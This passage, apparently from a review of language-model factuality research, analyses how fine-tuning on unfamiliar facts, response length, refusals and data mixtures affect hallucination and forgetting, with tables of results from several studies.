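The form of the responses may strongly affect truthfulness. LIMA's responses contain about 44 claims each, compared with about 9 in LFRQA's. With the original data, adding LIMA to LFRQA lowered truthfulness at every amount of LFRQA, for both models and on both tests. At 10% of LFRQA, Llama's truthfulness on Biography fell from 56.54 to 50.97, while its informativeness rose from 22.1 to 34.7. The extra unfamiliar facts could have caused the drop in truthfulness, or the model could have learned from LIMA's long responses to write more about people it knew little about.

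The gain in truthfulness has a p-value of about $10^{-11}$, but this overstates the certainty because the test treats the settings as independent, though they all draw on the same LFRQA examples. It is more persuasive that the gain appeared in two models from different developers.

Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the unfamiliar claims and marking them as uncertain, a method they call UNITref. They left each training response unchanged but added a final section listing the claims about which the base model is uncertain, or a general statement of low confidence if there were more than ten. When they scored the answers without this section, truthfulness did not differ significantly from that after ordinary training. Marking a claim as doubtful after asserting it does not seem to undo the harm from training on it, but in the short-answer experiments, replacing the unfamiliar answer with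 "I don't know" did prevent the harm.

The lists were also a poor guide to errors. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that a model listed and the share of true claims that it left unlisted. This average was between 49% and 55%, while random listing would give 50%. CCP rarely exceeded 65%, even with the best threshold. A model can be confident of something false or unsure of something true, so a measure that helps select training claims won't necessarily be good for detecting errors afterwards.

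### Comparing methods on the same data

Becker and colleagues applied UNITcut, Recall Rewrite, FLAME and Evidence Rewrite to the same 3,468 Open Assistant examples. They trained Qwen 3 4B on each version for five epochs with the same settings. In FLAME, Lin and colleagues train a model on its own responses to factual requests. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's responses, then has the model expand them, checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones.

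The numbers of false claims in the table are calculated from the published counts and rates. The first four columns of figures are for Biography.

| Training data | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Claims judged false | Supported-claim rate | Rate on WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
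| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite has the highest rates, but UNITcut gives the clearest evidence about unfamiliar claims. After UNITcut, the model described almost exactly as many people as after ordinary training and made almost exactly as many true claims about them, but about a third fewer false ones. On WildHalu, true claims rose slightly and false ones fell by about a quarter. The improvement therefore did not come from refusals or at the expense of true claims. The biographies did become shorter, from about 28 claims to 22, but the claims lost were on balance false.

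FLAME did not help, probably because it trains the model to repeat its own errors. Evidence Rewrite tests this explanation by removing those errors. Its rate on Biography was 37.8% without the step that expands the responses and 42.3% with it, compared with 34.0% for FLAME. Removing false claims from the model's own text seems to help, though training on the filtered responses also leads to answers with fewer true claims.

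Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on Biography comes with its refusals, as the earlier worked example showed for the same two models. Becker and colleagues also trained a version with the same rewritten answers but 100 refusals in the training data instead of 302. It declined 66 biographies, and its supported-claim rate on the rest was 43.9%, slightly below UNITcut's. So without most of the refusals, two quite different ways of detecting unknown claims gave similar results, both well above the 36.0% for the original responses. A stricter rule, requiring more agreeing answers before a claim counted as known, gave a rate of 49.8% with the same number of training refusals.

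The benefit seen in Qwen also appeared in OLMo 3 7B, where Recall Rewrite raised the supported-claim rate from 37.3% to 47.3% on Biography and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu. As with Qwen, the model also declined to write far more biographies, 120 instead of 3. Each method changes more than the familiarity of the claims, so the paper's experiment with different shares of known claims is a better test of the cause.

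### Questions that have no answer

Biography covers only real people, so it measures fabrication incompletely. Becker and colleagues therefore used UnknownBench, where half of the questions in each part were answerable and a model should decline the rest. In FalseQA, the unanswerable questions have false premises. In NEC, they are about invented concepts with plausible names, and in RefuNQ, they are ordinary questions with nouns replaced by things that do not exist.

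They report the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined and the share of its refusals that were correct. Answerable and unanswerable questions are equally common, so the share of answerable questions it wrongly declined can be calculated from these figures. Each table cell shows the percentage of unanswerable questions declined, followed by the calculated percentage for answerable ones.

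| Questions declined | Original responses | UNITcut | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% / 12% | 59% / 17% | 64% / 23% |
| NEC | 44% / 12% | 38% / 14% | 66% / 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% / 24% | 62% / 32% | 79% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model decline many more questions about things that do not exist. It also made the model decline about twice as many questions that have answers, including almost half of those in RefuNQ. The model became somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart on NEC and RefuNQ, but slightly worse on FalseQA.

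Becker and colleagues emphasise that Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 score on all three parts, between 68.7 and 69.9. F1 combines the two shares they report. But with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declined every question would score 66.7, so the F1 scores mostly reflect more frequent refusals.

UNITcut reduced false claims about real people but helped little with questions about invented concepts. On NEC, the model declined fewer unanswerable questions and more answerable ones than it did after ordinary training. Filtering claims can evidently raise the supported-claim rate without making a model less likely to invent an answer about something that does not exist. Recall Rewrite's training data includes refusals that directly teach the model to decline when it lacks the facts, which probably explains much of the difference between the two methods.

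The filtering did little damage to other abilities. On four tests covering programming, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions, the average score was 69.8 after ordinary training and 68.9 after Recall Rewrite. The mathematics score fell by 2.3 points, and Becker and colleagues found ordinary reasoning mistakes but no refusals among the errors. The score for following instructions fell by 3.2 points because the model declined 30 of the 541 requests, mostly ones for creative writing. The two models did equally well on the remaining requests. These refusals are surprising after training on facts that the model knows, and they suggest that refusing spread beyond questions of fact.

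### Does ordinary instruction tuning make a model forget?

None of these tests shows whether the models lost facts they could produce before fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, a public dataset of varied instructions with responses from an OpenAI model. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples for five epochs.

To measure forgetting, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B find Alpaca examples that contain factual knowledge and extract the facts. They turned each fact into a short question, classified the questions with SLiCK and set aside 1,000 for testing. Of these, 229 were HighlyKnown, and the accuracy figures below are percentages of those 229. The table also includes the two methods for preventing forgetting described earlier, self-distillation and training only the attention layers.

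| Epochs of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 82.1 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 81.7 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

Kaplan and colleagues emphasise the fall from the peak of 86.9% to 79.5%, a loss of 7.4 points, or 17 questions. The loss from the base model's score is only 2.6 points, or six questions.

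The base model probably scored only 82% on facts labelled HighlyKnown because it had not yet learned how to respond to a bare question. Fine-tuning teaches it the format, which raises accuracy, but may also make it forget facts, which lowers accuracy. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model measures only the net effect, so improvement in format can hide forgetting. A developer can still use this comparison to judge whether the finished model is less reliable than the base model, and here it is only slightly less reliable, if at all.

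The fall from the peak comes closer to measuring forgetting, because the model has learned the format by the time it reaches the peak. But it also tends to exaggerate the loss, because Kaplan and colleagues took the highest value from all three runs, and the highest of many noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck. With 229 questions, a single answer changes the score by 0.4 points.

The best baseline would be a model trained in the same way on Alpaca without the unknown facts, but Kaplan and colleagues made that comparison only with short questions. The nearest substitutes are the two protective methods, which finished 5.7 and 6.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning. But both limit how much the model learns or changes in general, so the gap can't be attributed to unknown facts alone. The experiment is consistent with forgetting in ordinary instruction tuning, at less than half the size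 of the 15-point fall in the short-question experiment, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

Ordinary fine-tuning improved factual accuracy through the third epoch. Developers often decide when to stop training by how much a judge model prefers the fine-tuned model's answers. By this measure, the best stopping point was the fourth epoch, when accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%. Gekhman and colleagues anticipated this problem when they warned that early stopping might protect less well in mixed training.

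### Factual benchmarks that do not fall

Other researchers have found that instruction tuning leaves factual knowledge intact or improves performance on tests of it. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on several instruction datasets, including LIMA, Alpaca and the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They tested the models on part of the Open LLM benchmark, a collection of mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness.

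The base model averaged 53.1%. Training on all of Alpaca raised the average slightly, and training on its 1,000 longest examples raised it by about a point. Training on LIMA raised it to 55.9%. The best result, 56.5%, came from adding random noise while training on the longest Alpaca examples, which GPT-3.5 had revised to improve their style and detail. *Long Is More for Alignment* concludes that instruction tuning can improve factuality if developers choose the data carefully. It also acknowledges earlier experiments in which training on ChatGPT's responses left benchmark scores unchanged or lowered them.

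Wu and colleagues reply that unfamiliar knowledge can harm truthfulness even after only a few epochs. Their experiments support this for long answers, but they did not repeat the benchmark tests, so the two findings do not contradict each other. On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to recognise the correct option, and it can't lose marks by inventing extra details. To write a biography, it has to recall each fact and decide which ones to include.

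Multiple-choice scores can also rise when a model has learned no new facts. *Long Is More for Alignment* notes that its models all started from the same base model and so presumably had the same factual knowledge. The differences in their scores probably reflect how well each had learned to carry out the task. The early rise in accuracy on Alpaca facts has a similar explanation.

In the method comparison by Becker and colleagues, multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to the accuracy of long answers. Across the five versions of the Open Assistant data in the table above, scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, ranged only from 52.2 to 55.5, while the supported-claim rate on Biography ranged from 34.0% to 56.2%. UNITcut scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary training on TruthfulQA but 9.1 points higher on Biography. A developer who looked only at TruthfulQA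 would have concluded that removing unfamiliar claims did slight harm.

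## Are unknown claims the cause, or the length and style that come with them?

Deleting unfamiliar claims from instruction data also shortens the responses, turns some of them into refusals, and leaves gaps that a rewriting model fills in its own words. Each of these changes could raise a model's supported-claim rate by itself, so the gains from filtering do not prove that the unfamiliar claims caused the harm.

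Length is the most obvious alternative, because it affects accuracy even without any training. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested why GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate as they got longer. The model seemed to run out of facts it knew well, since accuracy fell further when a long text stayed on one topic than when it moved between several. Early mistakes had little effect on later sentences. When the researchers put an error into the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue, accuracy fell by 14 points in the first sentence, half a point in the second, and not at all in the rest. Because longer texts tend to be less accurate, a model that learns to write less can look more accurate even if it knows no more and guesses as readily as before.

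### Varying only the share of known claims

Becker and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the familiarity of the claims from the other changes. They used the labels from Recall Rewrite to make three versions of the Open Assistant data for Qwen 3 4B. The all-known version kept only the factual claims that the base model could recall, the all-unknown version kept only the unknown ones, and the half-known version kept equal numbers of each in every response. All three also kept claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. The prompts and training settings were the same across versions, and each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

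In the table below, the number of claims per biography is calculated from the published counts.

| Share of known claims | Claims per training response | Biographies declined (of 500) | Claims per biography | Supported-claim rate, Biography | WildHalu prompts declined (of 500) | Supported-claim rate, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 18 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 22 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
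| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 19 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

The training responses still differed in length, because unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so fewer could be kept. But this difference should have lowered the accuracy of the model trained on the all-known version, which had the longest responses, and that model was still the most accurate. The all-known and all-unknown models also wrote biographies of about the same length. Their difference in accuracy is therefore hard to attribute to length, and the number of refusals in the training data cannot explain it either.

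The largest change is in how often the models declined to answer. Each model had trained on 302 refusals, yet one declined to write 214 biographies and another only four. Kang and colleagues' experiments with "I don't know" suggest a reason. Their model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions only when its training data paired abstentions with unfamiliar questions. In the all-known version, every answer uses facts the model can recall, and the refusals tend to replace responses that contained more facts it could not recall, so the model can learn to decline when it lacks the facts. In the other two versions, it also learns to answer with facts it lacks, so unfamiliarity no longer distinguishes refusals from answers.

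The results on UnknownBench fit this explanation. The all-known model had the highest F1 score for refusals on all three parts. On questions about invented concepts and non-existent things, the half-known and all-unknown models refused unanswerable ones only about as often as models trained by the other methods, and a larger share of their refusals were mistaken.

### How much of the gain comes from declining?

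Some of the all-known model's lead must come from declining the harder biographies. Becker and colleagues compared two of their other models, one trained on the original responses and one trained with Recall Rewrite, on the 248 people whom both described. The model trained on the original responses averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, or about 49% true, compared with 36% over everyone it described. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false ones, or about 56% true. Roughly 12 points of the 20-point gap between the two models' published rates therefore come from the choice of people, and 8 from what the models wrote about them.

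Becker and colleagues do not give the same comparison for the three versions with different shares of known claims, but it can be roughly estimated. About 22% of the ordinary model's claims about the people Recall Rewrite declined to describe were true. If the half-known model was equally inaccurate about the people the all-known model declined to describe, leaving them out would raise its share of true claims from 39.5% to about 52%, almost exactly the all-known model's score. On WildHalu, the same calculation raises the half-known model's share from 78.7% to about 82%, compared with 84.7% for the all-known model.

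If these estimates are about right, the experiment is good evidence that unknown claims in training make a model answer when it should decline, which is a form of fabrication. It is much weaker evidence that they make the model less accurate about people it would have described without them.

### Why half-known and all-unknown data gave the same result

In the short-answer experiments, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown examples the model had learned. Here, almost all of the change came between 100% and 50% known, with hardly any between 50% and 0%.

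Part of the reason may be how the researchers built the half-known version. Most responses contain more known claims than unknown ones, so making the numbers equal mainly means deleting known claims. The published averages imply that a half-known response contained at least two-thirds as many unknown claims as an all-unknown one, so the two versions differed much less in their number of unknown claims than the percentages suggest. Another possible reason is that a moderate number of unknown claims is enough to stop a model from learning when to decline, and adding more makes little difference.

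The experiment did not test shares of known claims between 50% and 100%, the range where ordinary instruction data lies. About 79% of the factual claims in the original Open Assistant responses were known to Qwen. Yet the model trained on those responses did worse than the all-unknown model, with supported-claim rates of 36.0% on Biography and 76.6% on WildHalu. Refusals do not explain the difference on Biography, since each model declined only four prompts. But the original responses were longer, at 18.5 claims on average, and the model trained on them wrote about 28 claims per biography instead of 19. The original data also had more examples and no added refusals. These differences evidently outweighed a large difference in the share of known claims.

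Becker and colleagues note that they ran this experiment on only one base model and one dataset. The gap between the all-known model and the other two is large, but the other two differ from each other by less than half a point, which is too little to interpret.

### Refusals and rewriting in the filtered data

Some refusals in Recall Rewrite's training data are not responses to missing knowledge. GPT-5 mini decides whether enough of a response remains after filtering, and it sometimes refuses without a good reason. In seven of the 302 refusals, it had not removed a single claim. One of these was a logic puzzle that asked whether the user had eaten any pizza today, given that all pizzas are food and the user had eaten no food today. In 114 of the refusals, it had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims. Code appears in 31% of the original responses that became refusals and in 14%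 of the others. Training on such examples teaches a model to refuse for reasons unrelated to what it knows, which may explain why Recall Rewrite declined requests for jokes and poems.

In Recall Rewrite, the median rewritten answer kept 97% of the characters in the original, and more than a third of the answers lost no claims. A new writing style is therefore unlikely to explain Recall Rewrite's results. It is more plausible as an explanation for UNITcut's, because there GPT-4o composes a new answer from the remaining claims.

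One comparison varies how strictly Recall Rewrite filters claims. The strict rule requires two agreeing answers to each of three questions, instead of one agreeing answer to each of two questions. Every version of the training data in this comparison contained 100 refusals.

| Rule for known claims | Biographies declined | Claims per biography | Supported-claim rate, Biography | Supported-claim rate, WildHalu |
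|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 66 | 16 | 43.9% | 82.8% |
| Strict | 65 | 15 | 49.8% | 82.3% |

The two models declined almost the same number of biographies and wrote biographies of similar length, but the stricter filter gave a rate about 6 points higher. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that unfamiliar claims affect what a model writes as well as when it declines. However, the models may have declined to write about different people, and there was no gain on WildHalu.

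The comparison on the same 248 people is harder to interpret. On average, the biographies from Recall Rewrite had 4.4 fewer true claims and 7.6 fewer false ones than those from the ordinary model. The ordinary model could get the same result by stopping 12 claims earlier, if about 37% of the omitted claims were true. That is plausible, since claims late in a biography tend to be less accurate than earlier ones.

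Some individual answers changed in ways that stopping early cannot explain. The ordinary model described Monocle3, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, as a device implanted in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease. Recall Rewrite described it correctly. But Recall Rewrite did worse on the Pokémon character Glaceon, giving it wings and making 15 false claims, compared with four from the ordinary model.

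### Copying from the training data

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuned models make mistakes by reusing pieces of their training responses in the wrong place. They trained several models, mainly from the Llama 2 family, on datasets including LIMA, Alpaca and Dolly, a set of instructions and responses written by people. Four experts then marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or did not help with the request.

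About 72% of the marked phrases also appeared in the training data. The experts looked for the source of 1,000 of them and traced 87% to training examples about similar concepts. For instance, when a model was asked for the largest and shortest words in English, part of its answer came from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

The overlap suggests that copying may cause errors, but a large dataset will contain many ordinary phrases by chance, and Ghosh and colleagues note that models also reuse training material in accurate answers. Showing that copying causes errors would require testing whether false phrases overlap with the training data more often than true ones do. The experts' judgement that an example caused a mistake is also weaker evidence than retraining the model without that example and checking whether the mistake persists.

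Copying was much rarer with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The experts traced only 13.9% of 500 false or unhelpful phrases to the training data. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the factual accuracy of Llama 2 7B at 3.42 after LoRA training on Alpaca and 2.07 after full fine-tuning on the same data. Both models saw the same responses, so unfamiliar facts in the data do not always do the same amount of damage. But LoRA mainly changed how the model began its answers and which stylistic words it chose, so the model probably learned fewer of the unfamiliar facts as well as copying less. The comparison therefore fits both explanations.

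Interference between similar facts could also produce the errors that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Kaplan and colleagues propose a model in which learning a new fact raises the score of its answer for similar subjects, so wrong answers should often come from training examples about similar subjects. In this model, training on a known fact changes little because the model already predicts the answer. If copying is a separate cause, by contrast, known claims should turn up in the wrong place as often as unknown ones. Researchers could test this by labelling the source of each copied phrase as known or unknown to the base model. In the short-answer experiments, long training on known facts alone did little damage, which suggests that copying is not enough to cause the harm there.

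Ghosh and colleagues also tested the effect of long responses by having GPT-4 shorten the responses in LIMA. In a comparison by human experts, the model trained on the shorter versions hallucinated less. When asked to explain probability, for example, the model trained on the original LIMA wrote a long list that included the false statement that the letter π usually denotes a probability, while the other model gave a brief definition. The published factual accuracy ratings cover the shortened data only with LoRA, so the result for full fine-tuning depends on the human comparison. Shortening the responses also removes facts, many of which the model may not have known. This is the filtering studies' problem in reverse, since the experiment changes length deliberately and the number of unfamiliar claims as a side effect.

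### Learning from a larger model

Developers often train small models on responses from larger ones. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, proposed that this increases hallucination because the larger model has knowledge that the smaller one lacks. They used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and built a training set from each model's answers to TriviaQA questions, keeping correct answers and replacing wrong ones with "I don't know". They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each set for one to five epochs and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

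The figures below are averages over the five tests, calculated from the published counts.

| Source of training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13-billion model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

In the headline result, training on the larger model's data produced 125% more wrong answers on average. But the model answered about 1,575 more questions, and half of these additional answers were right. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 91% to 84%.

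Wee and Baghdadi acknowledge that the larger model's training set contained fewer "I don't know" responses, because that model got more questions right. A model trained on fewer such responses may learn to answer more often, including when it is less sure. This could explain the increase in wrong answers even if the match between the data and the model's knowledge made no difference.

Separating the two explanations would require both training sets to have the same number of "I don't know" responses and differ only in where those responses are placed. Kang and colleagues' control run suggests that placement matters, but the size of its effect in Wee and Baghdadi's experiment is unknown.

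A larger model's responses may also differ in style, and short trivia answers can't be used to test the effect of that difference. Liu and colleagues' comparison of real and fictional biographies is the best evidence that style is not the whole explanation, because GPT-4 wrote both sets.

### Training a model to write more

Training can also make a model's answers longer without introducing outside facts. Lin and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to a Llama 2 70B model they had already fine-tuned on human responses. The model generated all the new responses itself and selected the preferred ones by how well they followed the instruction, so it had no new human answers from which to learn unfamiliar facts.

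Even so, the model made about eight more false claims per biography than before, and only three or four more true ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this kind of change to rewards that favour longer and more detailed responses. Length may not be the only cause, because the model could also have learned to repeat claims it had made up. But the result shows that false claims can increase even when training adds no new facts from outside the model.

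If length fully explained the difference between a model trained on unfamiliar facts and one trained on familiar facts, the difference should disappear when both write the same amount about the same subjects. Researchers could test this by asking for biographies of a fixed length, or by comparing only the first ten claims in each answer. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* came closest to this test by matching the number of claims in the training responses, and models trained on recognised claims still did better.

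### An experiment that would settle the question

The cleanest test would use the same training text for two models that differ only in their knowledge. Length, wording and the number of refusals would then be identical, so any difference in the results would have to come from the models' knowledge.

Researchers could already run a simple version of this test with the data that Becker and colleagues released. They filtered the same Open Assistant responses separately for Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The two filtered sets average 16.5 and 16.6 claims per answer and contain 302 and 292 refusals. Each model could be trained on both sets. If filtering works by removing facts that a particular model does not know, each model should do better on the set filtered for it. If it works by shortening responses or adding refusals, both sets should work about equally well. Finding no difference would be hard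 to interpret, however, because the two models probably lack many of the same facts.

A stronger test would control what the models know, as Dang and colleagues did for short questions. They invented facts, taught some of them to a model through continued pretraining, and kept others unknown. They also left some of the taught facts out of fine-tuning to test for forgetting.

The same method could work for long answers. Researchers would invent two groups of people, A and B, with similar names and life stories. They would teach one copy of a base model about group A and another copy about group B, and teach both copies about a third group kept for testing. They would then fine-tune both copies on the same long biographies of group A, which would be familiar to one copy and new to the other. They would repeat the experiment with the groups reversed, with different proportions of known and unknown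 claims in each biography, and with other base models. At each checkpoint, they would measure how many of the unfamiliar facts the model had learned.

Three tests would then help distinguish these explanations. Short questions about the reserved group would measure factual forgetting. Requests about people neither copy had encountered would measure fabrication. Biographies of the reserved group, all the same length, would show whether the supported-claim rate falls when the models cannot raise it by writing less or declining. If unfamiliar facts are the cause, the copy that had not learned about group A should do worse on at least one of these tests, and the gap should grow as it learns more of the new facts. If length, style or the number of refusals is the cause, both copies should change by about the same amount.

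## Does a large, varied training mixture dilute the effect?

Most of the experiments described so far used at most about 16,000 training examples, many of which stated facts. Developers of instruction-tuned models often train on far larger mixtures that also contain programming, mathematics, translation and creative writing. If only a small part of such a mixture states facts that the base model lacks, the harm might become negligible.

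"Dilution" can mean reducing any of four quantities: the share of unknown facts in the whole training set, the absolute number of unknown facts, how often the model trains on each one, or their share within one knowledge type (one attribute across many entities, such as birth year). Adding more data does not reduce all four.

### The same facts in a small set and a large one

Suppose a developer has 10,000 facts that the base model does not know, all about which record label released an album. One training set combines them with 10,000 record-label facts that the model does know. Another contains the same 20,000 examples plus 880,000 requests for code, summaries and translations. Both training runs last three epochs.

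| Invented example | Set of 20,000 | Set of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts as a share of the whole set | 50% | 1.1% |
| Number of unknown facts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Presentations of each unknown fact | 3 | 3 |
| Unknown facts as a share of record-label questions | 50% | 50% |

The 880,000 extra examples change only the first row. They also increase the gap between one presentation of a fact and the next from about 20,000 examples to about 900,000.

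The short-answer experiments do not show whether the effect depends on the number of Unknown examples the model learns or on their share of the training set. Gekhman and colleagues used the share in their regression. But all their training sets had 6,142 examples, so the share and the number rose together, and using the number would fit the data equally well.

The two rules give very different predictions for the invented example. If the loss is 8.3 points multiplied by the share of learned unknown facts, the small set loses about 4.2 points and the large one about 0.1. If the loss is 8.3 points for every 6,142 unknown facts, both sets lose 13.5 points. These figures are only illustrations, because the regression is valid only within the range tested, as Gekhman and colleagues note.

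### Reasons to expect dilution

The best argument for dilution is that the short-answer harm appeared as the model learned the unknown facts, so a model that never learns them should show little of it. Dang and colleagues consider one to five epochs typical, and after three epochs on a small dataset, their model could reproduce only about half of the unknown training facts. In a large mixture it would probably learn fewer, since hundreds of thousands of other examples would change its parameters between repetitions of a fact.

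A large mixture may also contain more facts that the model already knows. In the interference account, training on these facts could protect them by making the right answers more likely relative to the wrong ones. That protection would depend on which facts the mixture contains, and the 880,000 extra examples in the invented case might provide very little.

### Reasons to doubt it

A model could learn to guess without memorising any of the unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues propose that the model learns what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like, and that familiar examples do not affect that pattern. The benefit of early stopping in the short-answer experiments does not refute this, because those tests would miss most new fabrication.

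A moderate amount of unknown material may also be enough to establish the habit, as Becker and colleagues' results with half-known training data suggest. They did not test a mixture with 1% unknown claims, so it is unclear how little would be enough.

In the vermilion experiments by Sun and colleagues, priming still appeared with one new text in every 160 training examples, so one kind of spread can persist when new texts are a small share of the data. When they inserted two texts on different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did alone. But new texts were still far more frequent in their training data than in the invented large set, and priming is weak evidence about accuracy.

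Real mixtures seldom grow as the invented one does, by adding only examples without unknown facts. As a real mixture grows, the share of unknown claims may fall while their number rises many times over. In the Open Assistant data, Becker and colleagues found 8,199 claims unknown to Qwen 3 4B in 3,467 responses, or about 2.4 per response. At that rate, a mixture of 900,000 responses would contain around 2.1 million unknown claims. Programming and mathematics examples would lower the figure, but even a tenth of it would be more than 200,000.

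### When one type of fact is entirely unknown

Dang and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts within one knowledge type. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university subject and university, and taught 2,000 of them to Qwen 2.5 1.5B through continued pretraining. They drew the known facts for fine-tuning from half of those 2,000 people and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model.

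They first trained a model on known facts of all four types, then four others, each on data in which all the facts of one type were unknown. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The last column covers real facts from EntityQuestions.

| Type made unknown | Birth year | Death year | Subject | University | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
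| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Subject | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the type made unknown fell by about half or more every time. Accuracy on the three types that remained known fell by at most about 3 points. On EntityQuestions it fell by 2 to 6 points, a larger proportional loss because accuracy there started low. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to the known examples of the other three types in the training data.

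They then replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of one type with unknown facts, leaving the other types known. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training set, accuracy fell gradually at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated the type. When they removed those known facts, accuracy fell severely even at the lowest shares of unknown facts. The pattern was the same for the invented people and for EntityQuestions.

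If the training set used all 1,000 people, 5% of one type would be 50 facts. These would make up a little over 1% of the whole set if the known facts of that type were kept, and a little under 2% if the known facts were removed. The results were very different in the two cases, even though the number of unknown facts was the same and their overall share was nearly the same. Dang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity within a type matters more than the overall proportion of new knowledge.

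Another possible explanation for the comparison is that removing the known facts also deprives the model of practice in answering that type of question correctly. A useful control would leave the type out of fine-tuning. If accuracy on it were just as low, the missing practice would be the cause rather than the 50 unknown facts. The faster decline on EntityQuestions without the known facts suggests some wider damage, but that training set also had fewer known facts in total.

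Under both explanations, adding unrelated material would do little to protect a type of fact if all the training examples of that type are unknown. Varied instruction data probably includes such types. A base model may have learned most of the capitals and famous birthplaces in a mixture but almost none of the journal references, such as the citation "(Klämbt, 2009)" in LIMA. If references behave like the invented universities, training on many known capitals might not protect the few references the model can recall reliably.

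### Few epochs and many updates

Short training did not prevent the harm in these experiments. When one type was entirely unknown, accuracy on that type was 52% lower than the all-known model's after one epoch, 53% lower after five and 49% lower after twenty. The model could reproduce about half of the unknown training facts after three epochs and more than 95% after twenty, but the harm did not clearly increase. Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B still lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy after a single epoch at half the usual learning rate.

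This is hard to reconcile with Gekhman and colleagues' results, in which a model trained only on Unknown facts and stopped early still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly. One likely reason is that the two models had learned their test facts to different degrees. HighlyKnown facts are by definition ones a model recalls reliably. Dang and colleagues' model had only recently learned its test facts, from between 5 and 50 paraphrases of each biography, and answered only about half of them even after training on known facts alone. Newly learned facts may be easier to disrupt. In the version with real facts, the loss on the affected type was smaller, at 37%, but still substantial after only three epochs. Stopping early therefore looks less reliable as protection than it did in the first experiments.

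Dang and colleagues also held the shares constant and varied the amount of training. They joined the questions and answers into running text and used it for one epoch of continued pretraining, again with one of the four types unknown. Reducing the batch size, cutting the text into shorter pieces and using ten times as much data all increase the number of parameter updates. The figures below are calculated averages of accuracy across the four types.

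| Training | Type known in training (%) | Type unknown in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Batch size cut from 16 to 1 | 41.7 | 4.8 |
| Text pieces cut from 512 tokens to 32 | 49.0 | 9.6 |
| Ten times as much data | 71.7 | 8.7 |

The loss grew from about 5 points to between 37 and 63, although one type in four was unknown in every row. The share of unknown facts alone cannot explain this growth, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the number of updates may determine the severity. The result does not show that a large, varied mixture would be equally harmful, because updates involving unknown facts increased along with the total. In the invented set of 900,000, most of the extra updates would come from other tasks.

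### Putting known facts last

The order of the examples also matters, according to an experiment with KnownPatch, a method that Dang and colleagues designed after measuring the model's attention weights. These weights control how much the model draws on each word of the question when it answers. As the share of unknown facts in a type rose, the model placed less weight on the person's name, and accuracy fell. Adding a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state reduced the loss of accuracy on the affected type and on EntityQuestions, so the weakened attention seems to cause at least part of the harm.

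Training on known facts had the opposite effect on attention, so another experiment added some at the end of training. The model first trained only on unknown facts of all four types. It then trained on known facts that made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total data. A comparison model received the same examples in random order.

KnownPatch beat the shuffled version at every ratio. With 20% known facts, accuracy on the invented people nearly matched that of a model trained on known facts alone, and accuracy on EntityQuestions was slightly higher. Even 5% improved accuracy substantially. When the known facts at the end left out one type, accuracy on that type still recovered considerably.

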